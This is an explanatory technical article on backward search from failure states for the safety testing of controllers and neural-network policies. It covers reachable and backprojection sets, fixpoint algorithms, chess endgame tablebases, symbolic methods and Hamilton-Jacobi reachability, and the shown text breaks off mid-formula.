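# Backward search from failure states: predecessors, reachability and safety testing

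## Failure states, predecessors and forward rollouts

Backward search is a way to check the safety of a system that acts step by step, such as a robot or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software. The analyst picks an outcome that must never occur, works out which situations could come immediately before it, then which could come before those, and continues until the search reaches a situation in which the system might start or until no earlier situations remain. By the 1980s, safety engineers were using it on models of equipment such as railway crossings. More recent work applies it to vehicles controlled by neural networks.

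The more familiar way to test a system is to run it forward and wait for something to go wrong. Much of this happens in simulation because formal verification may be impossible for a complex system and trying out an unfinished one in the real world may be dangerous, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*. The techniques they survey treat the controller as a black box, which the tester can run but not look inside.

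A state is everything about the system and its surroundings that, together with the next action, determines what can happen next. For a car near a pedestrian, it includes the position and speed of both, and whatever the car's software has stored. A transition is a step from one state to another. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The system under test is the agent or controller whose safety is in question. One action can have several outcomes, since the pedestrian may stop or walk on, so a state and an action determine a set of possible next states, sometimes with a probability for each.

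A failure state is a state the system must never enter, such as a collision. Somebody has to decide which states count as failures. Neogi's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models* (2002), calls the definition of a hazard somewhat arbitrary because it depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system. In one of its examples, a bank bets against a gambler. The bank could count only bankruptcy as the hazard, but it would be more sensible to set an earlier threshold, such as being down to its last $100.

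A rollout is one forward run of the policy from a starting state. A predecessor of a state is any state from which the system can reach it in one step.

### What rollouts cost

A made-up system with seven states can show how the two directions differ. S is the start state, G is a safe end state and F is the failure state. The agent has a choice only in state B.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
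| S | none to choose | A (probability 0.999) or B (0.001) |
| A | none to choose | G (0.99) or B (0.01) |
| B | left | G |
| B | right | C |
| C | none to choose | F (0.5) or G (0.5) |
| U | none to choose | F |

No transition leads from S to U, directly or indirectly. The policy under test chooses "right" in B.

A rollout from S reaches B directly with probability 0.001 and through A with probability 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, for a total of 0.01099. From B, the tested policy always goes to C, and half of those runs end in F. The failure probability from S, meaning the chance of reaching a failure state from S under this policy, is therefore 0.01099 × 0.5 = 0.005495.

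If the runs are independent, the first failure takes 1/0.005495, or about 182 runs, on average. The average is a poor guide to how long a tester should persist, though: the chance that 182 runs in a row all end safely is still about 37%. With failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 543.7,

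so the tester needs 544 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. When p is small the answer is always close to 3/p.

A single observed failure also shows only one route to failure. In this system, ten out of eleven failures pass through A, and the direct route from S to B, C and F occurs only once in 2,000 runs. A tester needs about 5,990 runs for a 95% chance of observing the direct route, and roughly 18,100 to estimate the failure probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

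These numbers are small because failure is fairly likely in the example. For safety-critical systems that may fail only once in a billion hours, Neogi puts the necessary testing at 115,000 years or more. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so that much testing would produce about one failure on average. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about three times as long. Running many simulators in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of simulated hours needed. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) also describes rollouts as a potentially inefficient way to find rare failures in driving simulation.

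Nearly 99 of every 100 rollouts from S are wasted because they never visit B, the only state where the policy makes a decision. A tester who could start the system in B would need five runs, instead of 544, for a better than 95% chance of a failure. Tracing predecessors back from F shows the tester that B is the place to start. The predecessors of F are C and U. C can be entered only from B, via "right", and B only from S or A. A can be entered only from S. After four steps back, the search has found every route to failure, however improbable.

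### Three sets of dangerous states

Which states "could have led to failure" depends on what we assume about the agent's actions. The search might look for states from which failure is possible under at least one choice of actions, under the policy being tested, or whatever the agent does.

Write T(s, a) for the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s, and let X be the states that the search has already marked, at the outset only the failure states. A new state s then joins

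- the backward reachable set if, for some permitted action a, some state in T(s, a) lies in X;
- the backprojection set of a policy π if some state in T(s, π(s)) lies in X, where π(s) is the action that π chooses in s;
- the unsafe region if, for every permitted action a, some state in T(s, a) lies in X.

The search repeats the chosen test with the enlarged set X until it finds no new states to add. The backward reachable set then contains every state from which some permitted actions and some outcomes lead to failure. The backprojection set contains every state from which the given policy can reach failure. The unsafe region contains every state from which no policy can guarantee avoiding failure.

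| Set | Actions | Outcomes | If the policy goes right in B | If the policy goes left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward reachable set | some | some | F, C, U, B, A, S | F, C, U, B, A, S |
| Backprojection set | the policy's own | some | F, C, U, B, A, S | F, C, U |
| Unsafe region | all | some | F, C, U | F, C, U |

Only the backprojection set changes with the policy. It always contains the unsafe region, because the tested policy cannot rule out failure where no policy can. It also always lies within the set of states from which some policy can reach failure, because the tested policy is one such policy for every state in the backprojection set. C belongs to the unsafe region even though half the runs from it end well, because the agent cannot rule out failure from there. Under the tested policy, failure can also follow from S, A and B, but a policy that goes left in B would prevent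 it.

The backward reachable set is less precise, since it includes states from which an agent would fail only by choosing unusually bad actions, but it requires no knowledge of the policy. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) points out that it is particularly useful when the controller is a black box or does not exist yet. Once a policy exists, the set also gives an outer limit for the search, because it contains the backprojection set, as *DRIP* (2022) notes in its definitions.

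Authors use these names differently, so readers comparing papers need to check the quantifiers ("some" or "all") in each definition. Usage differs even between two papers that Katz and Kochenderfer co-wrote. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "backreachable" sets, for which some control within the vehicle's limits suffices, from backprojection sets, for which the neural network supplies the control. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses "backward reachable set" for systems whose network is already fixed, which the earlier paper would call a backprojection set.

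Control theorists often speak of minimal and maximal backward reachable sets. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains that the set is minimal when the controller tries to steer away from the target and maximal when it tries to steer towards it. If the target consists of failure states, the minimal set is the unsafe region. Mitchell (2007) calls this set the "backward reach set" and describes it as "uncontrollably unsafe".

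The maximal set is easier to misread. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023), it contains the states from which a controller can steer into the target despite worst-case disturbances. This definition suits a goal that the system ought to reach. Applied to F in the example, it would include U but miss B, because an agent in B can risk failure but cannot force it. Akinwande and colleagues define "must" predecessors, which are certain to reach a set, for goals and "may" predecessors, which could reach it, for states to avoid. In the example, C is a "may" predecessor of F and U is a "must" predecessor.

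Some definitions collect the states that reach the target after exactly a given number of steps, while others, often called "tubes", collect those that reach it at any moment up to then. *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2006) compares eight such constructions, forward and backward. All eight are valid for safety analysis if the system's inputs are assumed to be the worst possible, but only the backward tube always gives the correct answer if the inputs are chosen to keep the system safe. The choice of construction therefore matters for the unsafe region, whose definition assumes the best possible policy. Mitchell also warns that the backward constructions are more prone to numerical problems.

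### What each direction can find

A rollout visits only states that the system can reach, whereas backward search can also return unreachable ones. In the example, it returns both C and U, without indicating that U is irrelevant to a system that starts in S. Rober and colleagues encounter this problem with vehicles. An obstacle's position alone does not determine which earlier states are realistic, and if the search allows very high speeds, the set of positions from which the vehicle could hit the obstacle becomes very large. They therefore require the analyst to specify beforehand a region that contains all the states the system could plausibly have been in.

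Unlike the three sets, rollouts also show how often a state leads to failure, at least if the simulator or test track resembles the conditions of use. S and C both belong to the tested policy's backprojection set, but failure follows in about one in 182 runs from S and in half of the runs from C.

The most practical advantage of rollouts is that they need only something to run, not a model. Backward search needs a description of the transitions, and its results apply to the real system only as far as that description is accurate. Neogi ranks this as the second most serious limitation, after the labour of building the model. Suppose the engineer had overlooked the transition from A to B. Backward search would then classify A as harmless, and the failure probability calculated from the same model would be 0.0005, eleven times too low. Rollouts of the real system would still go through A to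 B, and the tester would eventually notice.

Rollouts cannot prove that a policy never fails. The policy that goes left in B never fails from S, but after 544 clean runs the tester can claim only, with 95% confidence, that its failure probability is below about 0.55%. More runs will lower this bound but never bring it to zero. Backward search proves that the policy cannot fail from S, because S is not in its backprojection set, although the proof is again only as good as the model. Akinwande and colleagues report that testing on samples is widespread in industry because it can handle large systems, but that it cannot provide formal guarantees.

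Failures can also be hard to reproduce. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, discuss robots whose path planners generate candidate routes at random. Such a system as a whole is generally so sensitive to its starting conditions that reproducing a test can be essentially impossible, and engineers work hard to manoeuvre the robot into the behaviour they want to examine. With a list of predecessors, they at least know which state to aim for.

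### Origins in system safety

Engineers already reasoned backward in fault tree analysis, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use extensively. The analyst starts with an accident or hazard and breaks it into the combinations of component faults that would be enough to cause it. However, a fault tree has no transitions between states and contains little information about the order of events.

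In *Analyzing Safety and Fault Tolerance Using Time Petri Nets* (1985), Leveson and Stolzy extended the backward approach to Petri nets. In a Petri net, circles stand for conditions ("the gate is up"), bars stand for events ("the gate comes down"), and tokens on the circles mark the conditions that currently hold. The arrangement of tokens is the state. An event can occur only when all its input circles hold enough tokens. It then removes those tokens and puts new ones on its output circles. To search backward, Leveson and Stolzy swapped the inputs and outputs of every event, placed the tokens in a hazardous arrangement and ran the inverted net. They proved that the original net can get from its initial state to the hazard exactly when the inverted net can get from the hazard to the initial state. The inversion ignores timing, so the real delays may rule out some of the paths it finds.

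Their example was a railway crossing, and the hazard was a train in the crossing while the gate is up. They only had to work backward from the hazard to what they called a critical state, a low-risk state from which one continuation leads to the hazard and another does not, and then change the design so that the bad continuation could no longer occur. One remedy is an interlock, such as a warning signal that holds the train until the gate is down. Another is to ensure that the shortest time in which the train can enter the crossing exceeds the longest time the controller and gate need to respond. They then added breakdowns to the model and found three that could each cause the hazard alone: a train that ignores the signal, a gate that rises too early and a spurious command from the computer.

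They were not concerned with whether the bad path was truly reachable because, they argued, removing an accident that would never have happened does no harm. In the seven-state example, this argument supports dealing with U as well, in case some breakdown outside the model puts the system there. They acknowledge in a footnote to the same paper that such precautions can be stricter than necessary and hinder performance.

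The example also shows a gap in the definition of a critical state. With F as the only high-risk state, C fits the definition because it can lead to F or to G. But a coin toss decides which state follows C, and an interlock can't control the result. The designer has to go back one more state, to B, where the choice "right" can be forbidden. The definition of the unsafe region handles this case correctly because it treats actions and outcomes separately.

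Neogi, whose adviser at MIT was Leveson, moved the method from Petri nets to state machines, which list states and transitions explicitly. The Hazard Automaton Reduction Algorithm in Neogi's thesis works backward from a hazard to critical states and deletes the transitions that lead from those states towards the hazard. Neogi argues that repeated use makes every identified hazard unreachable and preserves every path from start to finish that passes only through low-risk states, provided that the machine has at least one such path. Neogi tries the method on an aircraft altitude switch and on part of a program that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, was developing to detect conflicts between flights. Cho, Hing and Cha (1996) stayed with Petri nets in *Safety analysis using colored Petri nets*, running a simulation backward from a hazard in the shutdown system of a Korean nuclear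 power plant.

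## Backward search in finite systems: the algorithm and its cost

In a system with finitely many states, backward search is a short loop. Its basic operation takes a set of states X and returns every state that can reach X in one step:

Pre(X) = {s : T(s, a) ∩ X ≠ ∅ for some permitted action a}

T(s, a) is again the set of states that can follow action a in state s, so the condition requires at least one of them to lie in X. The loop starts with the failure states as X₀ and computes

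Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ ∪ Pre(Xᵢ)

until a round adds nothing. The result is a fixpoint, a set that the step leaves unchanged. Every round but the last adds at least one state, so a system with n states needs at most n rounds. An analyst who only wants to know whether the system can fail may be able to stop earlier. In the standard procedure that Li, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Model Checking with Complementary Approximations*, summarise, the search checks each new layer for an initial state. If it finds one, the system is unsafe, and the layers give a path from that state to failure.

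For the backprojection set of a policy π, the loop considers only the action π(s). For the unsafe region, it requires the condition to hold for every permitted action. On the seven-state example, the rounds add these states:

| Round | Backward reachable set | Backprojection set, "right" in B | Backprojection set, "left" in B | Unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F | F | F |
| 1 | C, U | C, U | C, U | C, U |
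| 2 | B | B | nothing new | nothing new |
| 3 | A, S | A, S | | |
| 4 | nothing new | nothing new | | |

The columns first differ in round 2. B can reach C through "right", so it joins the backward reachable set and the backprojection set of a policy that goes right. B does not join the unsafe region, because "left" leads only to G. Under a policy that goes left, the backprojection set stops growing at the same point, and A and S never join it because they can reach failure only through B. In round 4, the search finds the longer route from S through A, but S is already in the backward reachable set.

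Read literally, the rule that a state is unsafe if every action in it can lead to failure would put a safe end state G with no actions into the unsafe region, because the condition is trivially true there. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) avoids this by giving goals and other end states an action that leads back to the same state.

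### Propagating unsafety in linear time

The loop above goes over the whole set again in each round. For the unsafe region, Schmalz and Jain describe an algorithm called Prop-U that handles each unsafe state only once:

1. Mark every failure state as unsafe and put it on a list.
2. Take a state s′ off the list. Find every state s and action a for which s′ is a possible outcome, and mark that action as dangerous in s.
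3. If s has no unmarked action left and is not yet marked itself, mark it as unsafe and put it on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

In the example, taking F off the list marks the only action in C and the only action in U, so both states go on the list. Taking C off marks "right" in B, but B still has "left". U has no predecessors. The list is now empty, and the algorithm has never visited A or S.

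Every state the algorithm marks is unsafe. Failure states are unsafe by definition. The algorithm marks any other state only when each of its actions can lead to an already marked state, so no choice of action there rules out failure.

The algorithm also marks every unsafe state. When it finishes, each unmarked state has at least one action whose outcomes are all unmarked, since otherwise step 3 would have marked the state. The agent can take such an action, arrive in an unmarked state and do the same again. It never reaches a failure state, because all failure states are marked. Every unmarked state is therefore safe, and choosing such an action in each one is a safe policy.

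The algorithm's worst-case running time is proportional to bm, where m is the number of state-action pairs and b is the maximum number of outcomes for each. There are at most bm transitions, and the algorithm looks at each one at most once, because each unsafe state goes on the list exactly once and the algorithm looks at the transitions into it only when it comes off. Step 3 takes little time if the program keeps a counter of unmarked actions for each state. According to Schmalz and Jain, value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of its successors, does at least as much work in its best case as Prop-U does in its worst.

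The idea behind Prop-U comes from reachability games, in which one player tries to reach certain positions and the other tries to prevent it. Here the agent tries to avoid the failure states, and the opponent picks the outcome of each action. Game theorists had long regarded the linear-time solution as folklore, and Prop-U adapts a version that Diekert and Kufleitner published in 2022.

A linear-time search is fast only if there are few transitions, and a short description can define a great many. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states.

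### Chess endgame tablebases

Chess endgames show how far backward search can go when a program stores every state separately. An endgame tablebase is a database that covers every legal arrangement of a few pieces, with either side to move. For each position, it holds the result under perfect play (win, draw or loss) and usually a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. Richard Bellman proposed building such databases in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis analysed several endings with three and four pieces.

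Here the losing side is the agent, its moves are the actions and the opponent's replies are the outcomes. Checkmate is the failure state, and the lost positions form the unsafe region. The generator starts with all positions in which Black is checkmated. It adds the positions from which White can move into that set, then those in which every Black move leads to a position already marked as won for White, and keeps alternating. The round in which a position is added gives its distance from mate. Positions that are never added are draws or wins for Black. Stalemate needs separate treatment for the same reason as G in the example. A stalemated player has no moves, so "every move loses" is trivially true, but the rules make the game a draw.

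A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so a program must finish the three-piece tables before it can complete the four-piece ones. A second program can then check each entry against the entries for positions one move later.

The longest forced win in chess with seven pieces takes 549 moves. A program searching forward from that position would have to search 1,097 single turns ahead to reach checkmate. The backward generator needs as many rounds, but each round only adds to the existing set of positions instead of multiplying the number of lines to examine.

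The number of positions limits which chess endings backward search can solve. For king and queen against king, symmetry reduces the defending king's possible squares to ten, which leaves at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements. In endings without pawns, each additional piece multiplies the count by about 60. All six-piece endings together have about 3.8 trillion positions, the seven-piece endings 424 trillion and the eight-piece endings about 38,000 trillion.

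A supercomputer at Moscow State University produced a seven-piece tablebase of 140 terabytes in 2012. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free one in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Their format reduced the size to 18.4 terabytes.

The eight-piece tables are still incomplete. In February 2026, the chess site Lichess announced in *Op1* that a partial set of 63 tebibytes was publicly available. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. These make up only about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that they include about half of those that arise in real games. Blocked pawns make the work easier because a program can hold the pair fixed and solve one pawn arrangement at a time, using about 82.5 gigabytes of memory. In the forum post *Tablebase suggestion* (2026),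 de Man, writing as syzygy, puts the requirement for the largest tables without pawns at 37.2 terabytes of working memory, at one byte per position.

Tablebases are exact only for the rules they model. Most leave out castling, and many also leave out the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The arrangement of pieces doesn't show how many such moves have passed, so it isn't a complete state under the full rules. A table without this count lists some positions as won even though the defender can claim a draw.

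### Testing chess engines against perfect play

Tablebase entries are exact, so researchers can use them to grade a player's moves more reliably than they could with a strong engine. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that tablebases play perfectly in the positions they cover, while engines find good moves in any position but usually cannot guarantee their quality.

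Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used three- and four-piece tablebases to measure errors in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. In this design, a neural network suggests moves and a tree search examines them. They tested an intermediate and a strong version, each with and without the search. Haque's thesis of the same title extended the tests to five pieces and related the strong network's performance to depth and sample size.

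*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style agents with exact solutions of two smaller games, Connect Four and Chomp. The agents learned to play well but did not routinely find the perfect move, in complete games or in randomly sampled states. An agent can get excellent results from the normal starting position and still make mistakes in positions it rarely visits. Its mistakes also affect the games it later learns from.

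The choice of opponent can change the result considerably. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) examined neural networks whose weights were derived directly instead of trained. In the ending with king and rook against king, one network forced mate in 61.79% of cases against a single optimal defender, but in only 8.66% when the test allowed every possible defence. The difference, about 53% of cases, consists of positions where the network beat the optimal defender but another defence would have escaped. This can happen because "optimal" refers to play against a perfect attacker, and the best defence against a flawed network can be different. The exhaustive test is the same calculation as a backprojection set, with the policy fixed and every outcome allowed. A second network, which read off the precomputed distance to mate, won every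 time in at most 16 moves, so this type of network was capable of perfect play.

These errors may matter little to a match result. In an informal test by one member of the *Tablebase suggestion* thread, the engine Stockfish played 50,000 fast games without tablebases against a copy that used them, and scored 49.82%. The test illustrates why a match score between two strong players is a poor measure of mistakes in particular states.

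### Sets as formulas

Tablebases list their states one by one. Symbolic search describes a whole set with a formula instead: "x ≥ 10" stands for infinitely many values of x. The program then has to apply the predecessor operator to the formula itself. Let z be the variables before a step and z′ the same variables after it. If the formula τ(z, z′) describes the possible transitions and φ describes the target set, the predecessors satisfy

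∃z′ (τ(z, z′) ∧ φ(z′)).

The preimage of φ is the set of states from which the system can reach a state satisfying φ in one step. If a step adds 3 to x and the target is x ≥ 10, the preimage is ∃x′ (x′ = x + 3 ∧ x′ ≥ 10), which simplifies to x ≥ 7. Removing the "there exists" in this way is called quantifier elimination. Without it, each round of the search would add variables to the formula and make the next round harder.

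*SMT-Based Safety Verification of Data-Aware Processes under Ontologies* (Calvanese, Gianola and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to business processes that consult a store of background facts. Each round includes two checks by a solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. If the preimage contains no state outside the accumulated set, the search has reached its fixpoint and the system is safe. If the current set contains an initial state, the system is unsafe and the solver can produce the steps that lead to failure.

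Their example is a university's hiring process, in which the failure is that a registered but ineligible user wins a job. The process copies the winner from a variable called "eligible", so one step before the failure that variable must already hold an ineligible user. The only transition that writes to the variable requires the applicant to be eligible. Any state in the preimage through this transition would have the same person both eligible and ineligible, so the preimage is empty. The other transitions lead back only to states in which the variable already holds an ineligible user, and at the start it holds nobody. The process is therefore safe for any number of applicants, and the search does not have to list them.

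With infinitely many states, the backward search may run forever. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and only goes down can never reach 5, but a backward search from 5 adds 6, then 7, then 8, without end. If the system is unsafe, the search eventually stops, because a path to failure has finitely many steps and the search goes back one step per round. While the search is still running, we can't tell from it whether the system is safe.

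Calvanese and colleagues prove that their search always terminates, because their language allows only finitely many formulas that differ in meaning over a fixed set of variables, and quantifier elimination keeps the number of variables from growing. *Formal Modeling and SMT-Based Parameterized Verification of Multi-Case Data-Aware BPMN* (Calvanese, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a richer kind of business process, any answer the search returns is correct, but guaranteeing an answer requires further restrictions on the process.

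For systems with finitely many states, programs often store the sets as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flow chart that tests one yes-or-no variable at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Branches that continue identically share their remaining nodes. For a fixed variable order, each set has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so the program can test for a fixpoint by checking whether two diagrams are the same.

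How much space the diagram saves depends on the set and on the order in which it tests the bits. For the set of all pairs of equal 20-bit numbers, a diagram that tests the first bit of both numbers, then the second bit of both, and so on, needs 62 nodes. If it tests the whole first number before the second, it needs more than a million, because it must have a separate node for each possible value of the first number. For some sets, no order gives a small diagram.

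### Which direction costs less

An exhaustive forward search visits every state that the system can reach from its start, while a backward search visits every state from which the system can reach failure. In the seven-state example, each search finds six states. The forward search includes G, which cannot lead to failure, and the backward search includes U, which the system cannot reach from its start.

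In larger systems, the two sets can differ enormously in size. A test usually begins in one state or a few, with every variable fixed, while a failure condition tends to constrain only a few variables. "The car is touching the pedestrian" leaves open the fuel level, the weather and the position of every other vehicle, and each combination of their values is a separate failure state. Most of these states may never occur, but backward search doesn't take the starting states into account, so it traces the predecessors of them all.

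Processing unreachable states is sometimes useful. A tablebase has to cover positions from any game, so its makers want results for all of them, and they do the work only once. Someone who asks about a single state would have to compute results they don't need.

Li and colleagues compared the two directions on real circuit designs with a tool they built, which works from both ends at once and has two modes. The first mode, which they call "backward", extends actual paths forward from the initial states and computes outer approximations of the sets of states that can reach failure. The second extends paths backward from the failure states and computes outer approximations of the sets that the initial states can reach. They ran both modes on 548 designs from a 2015 competition, with an hour for each. The first found failures in 80 designs, and the second found failures in 51 of those 80. They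 suspect that the failure states are an easier target because they far outnumber the initial states.

The second mode did better at proving safety. It solved 19 safe designs that neither the first mode nor either of two established methods could solve, while the first mode had only one such success. But these proofs come from the outer approximations, which run forward in the second mode, so the forward direction did better at both tasks, at least in this tool.

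Bounded model checking found the most failures, 116. It expresses all paths of a given length in one formula and lets the solver search for a failure in any order, but it cannot prove that no failure exists. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Assumptions Ordering in CAR-Based Model Checking*, later improved the first mode until it outperformed a leading implementation of bounded model checking at finding failures.

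### Deciding one state at a time

Schmalz and Jain made a more direct comparison for neural-network policies. Their algorithms are used in a testing procedure that looks for faults in a policy's decisions and must repeatedly check whether a safe policy exists from a given state. They compared two forward methods with unsafety propagation, an existing linear-time method for this check that was unusable on their problems.

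The older of these is TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025. Starting from the state being checked, it tries an action and follows each possible outcome as deep as it can. If an outcome is unsafe, it tries another action, and if every action has an unsafe outcome, it marks the state as unsafe. A path may return to a state already on it, because an agent that cycles forever never fails. But whether one state on a cycle is safe depends on the others, so TarjanSafe marks them as safe only after it has finished with the state where it first entered the cycle.

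With lucky guesses, TarjanSafe visits only the states of the smallest safe policy. A method that proves safety by checking a policy cannot visit fewer, because it must check that none of the policy's states is a failure state. In the worst case, TarjanSafe takes exponential time. Schmalz and Jain construct a system in which the start leads to either of two states, both of these lead to either of the same two states in the next layer, and so on for d layers, after which every path returns to the start. No state has more than one action, and there are no failure states. But all the states lie on cycles through the start, so TarjanSafe cannot mark any of them as safe until the end of the search, and it explores them again on each of the 2^d paths. With thirty layers, the system has 62 states and more than a billion paths. Unsafety propagation would finish immediately, because its list starts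 empty.

(The paper gives the lower bound as 2^m for m actions. The construction has 2d + 2 actions, so it actually establishes a bound of about 2^(m/2), which is still exponential.)

The iPI algorithm is a form of policy iteration. It starts with some policy and follows it forward from the state in question, looking for failures. On the way back, it marks a state as unsafe if every action available there can lead to a state already marked. It then changes the policy where necessary and repeats until the policy leads to no unsafe state or the starting state is itself marked unsafe.

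Suppose a tester asks whether B is safe in the seven-state example and the initial policy goes right. The search visits C, F and G, marks C as unsafe and leaves B unmarked because "left" is still available. The second pass goes left, reaches only G and confirms that B is safe. The search never visits A, S or U.

Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so a system with n states needs at most n passes. A pass examines each transition at most once, which gives a worst-case time proportional to bmn.

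One pass is not always enough, even if it ends with a policy that looks safe. The search may provisionally accept a state because it leads back to one still being examined. If the second state turns out to be unsafe, accepting the first was a mistake, and only another pass will reveal it.

| Algorithm | Best case, if the state is safe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential |
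| Unsafety propagation (Prop-U) | number of failure states | bm |
| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | bmn |

If the state is unsafe, all three can stop after one or two steps in the best case.

The experiments used policies from small neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, following a car and balancing a pendulum, and each run was limited to 12 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. Both forward methods performed about equally well on these tasks, and iPI decided almost all cases within a second. Schmalz and Jain then added a version of the game Flappy Bird designed to resemble TarjanSafe's worst case. In it, a bird must avoid obstacles forever and sometimes moves forward by chance. iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe on the game's safe states. The two methods did not differ significantly on its unsafe states,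 because both could prove the starting state unsafe without exploring every path.

They also tested iPI with actions tried in the model's order, in the learned policy's order of preference, and in random order. It found safe policies quickly with all three. The model's order was fastest because it required no sorting or shuffling.

Unsafety propagation does not appear in the plots because it ran out of memory. The tasks have up to 80 integer variables with values limited to 70. If each variable can take 70 values, there are about 10^147 states, and a failure condition that fixes two of the variables holds in about 10^144 of them. The algorithm has to list all of these failure states before it computes any predecessors. Its running time is linear in the number of transitions, but here that number is exponential in the length of the task description.

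Decision diagrams handled the first step, since a short condition such as "these two variables are equal" can have a small diagram, but they also ran out of memory after a few rounds of computing predecessors. A state belongs to the unsafe region only if every available action can lead there, so each round has to combine the preimages for all the actions, and the resulting sets no longer had a simple structure.

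The forward methods avoid both problems because they work backward only from failures they encounter. They also benefit from the structure of the tasks. A safe state often has a short cycle nearby in which the agent can stay forever, and finding this cycle shows that the state is safe. The failures that make a state unsafe are often close to it. A task with neither feature, such as one in which every safe policy must pass through millions of different states, would be much harder for these methods.

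Schmalz and Jain conclude that propagating the unsafe region seems fundamentally unsuitable for their problems. Their evidence covers only exact sets, stored as lists or decision diagrams. They did not try outer approximations like those in the hardware tools, which give up exactness to keep the formulas small. They also did not compare iPI with general planning programs that can solve the same problems once the models are translated, partly because that translation is difficult.

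## Continuous systems and neural-network controllers

A car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which here is 400/16 = 25 m. If the car is travelling at this speed less than 25 m from the obstacle, no controller can prevent a collision, so these states belong to the unsafe region.

Suppose the controller under test reacts one second late. At 20 m/s, the car travels another 20 m before it starts to brake, so it collides from anywhere within 45 m. Those distances are the controller's backprojection set at that speed. A controller that braked at once would have stopped in time from between 25 and 45 m, so a collision that begins there is caused by the tested controller's delay.

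Both limits depend on speed. At 10 m/s they are 6.25 and 16.25 m, and at 30 m/s they are 56.25 and 86.25 m. The state must therefore include speed as well as distance. For the late controller, it must also include how much of the one-second delay has passed. The 45 m limit applies when the delay begins.

Distance and speed vary continuously, so a program can't list the predecessors of a collision one by one, as it can in a finite system. The braking car has a simple formula for the edge of its unsafe region. For most systems nobody knows such a formula, so the analyst has to compute the edge numerically.

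### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it solves, computes the unsafe region of a continuous system. It starts by replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a trajectory reaches failure with a number. Let ℓ(x) be the signed distance from state x to the failure set, which is positive outside the set, zero on its edge and negative inside. The smallest value of ℓ along a trajectory shows how close the system came to failure, and the trajectory was safe exactly if this value is positive. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this change as turning a "game of kind", in which the only question is whether something happens, into a "game of degree".

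The game has two players. The controller chooses actions u that make the smallest distance as large as possible. A disturbance w, such as wind or another vehicle, makes it as small as possible. If both play perfectly from state x at time t until a final time T, the result is the value function

V(x, t) = max over u, min over w, of the smallest ℓ(x(τ)) for τ between t and T.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart horizontally. They treat one aircraft as the controller and the other as the disturbance. The calculation gives the disturbance an advantage by letting it respond to the controller's current action, though not to future ones. It does this because a guarantee has to cover the worst disturbance that could occur for the chosen action. The calculation doesn't assume that the other pilot is hostile or that the wind reacts to the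 steering.

The program computes V backward in time. At the final moment nothing more can happen, so V(x, T) = ℓ(x). For a short time step Δt before that,

V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over w, of V(x′, t + Δt) },

where x′ is the state that follows x. The first term accounts for a failure now, and the second for the best result that the controller can guarantee from the next moment on. This is the loop that computes the unsafe region of a finite system, with numbers instead of marks. As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

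min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0.

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V, the gradient, shows how V changes with each state variable.

The sign of V separates safe states from unsafe ones. As *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains, if V(x, t) ≤ 0, the disturbance can force the system into the failure set whatever the controller does. If V(x, t) > 0, the controller can keep the system a positive distance from the failure set until the final time.

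The braking car is simple enough to check by hand. Its signed distance is the distance d to the obstacle, and if the final time leaves it long enough to stop,

V(d, v) = d − v²/16,

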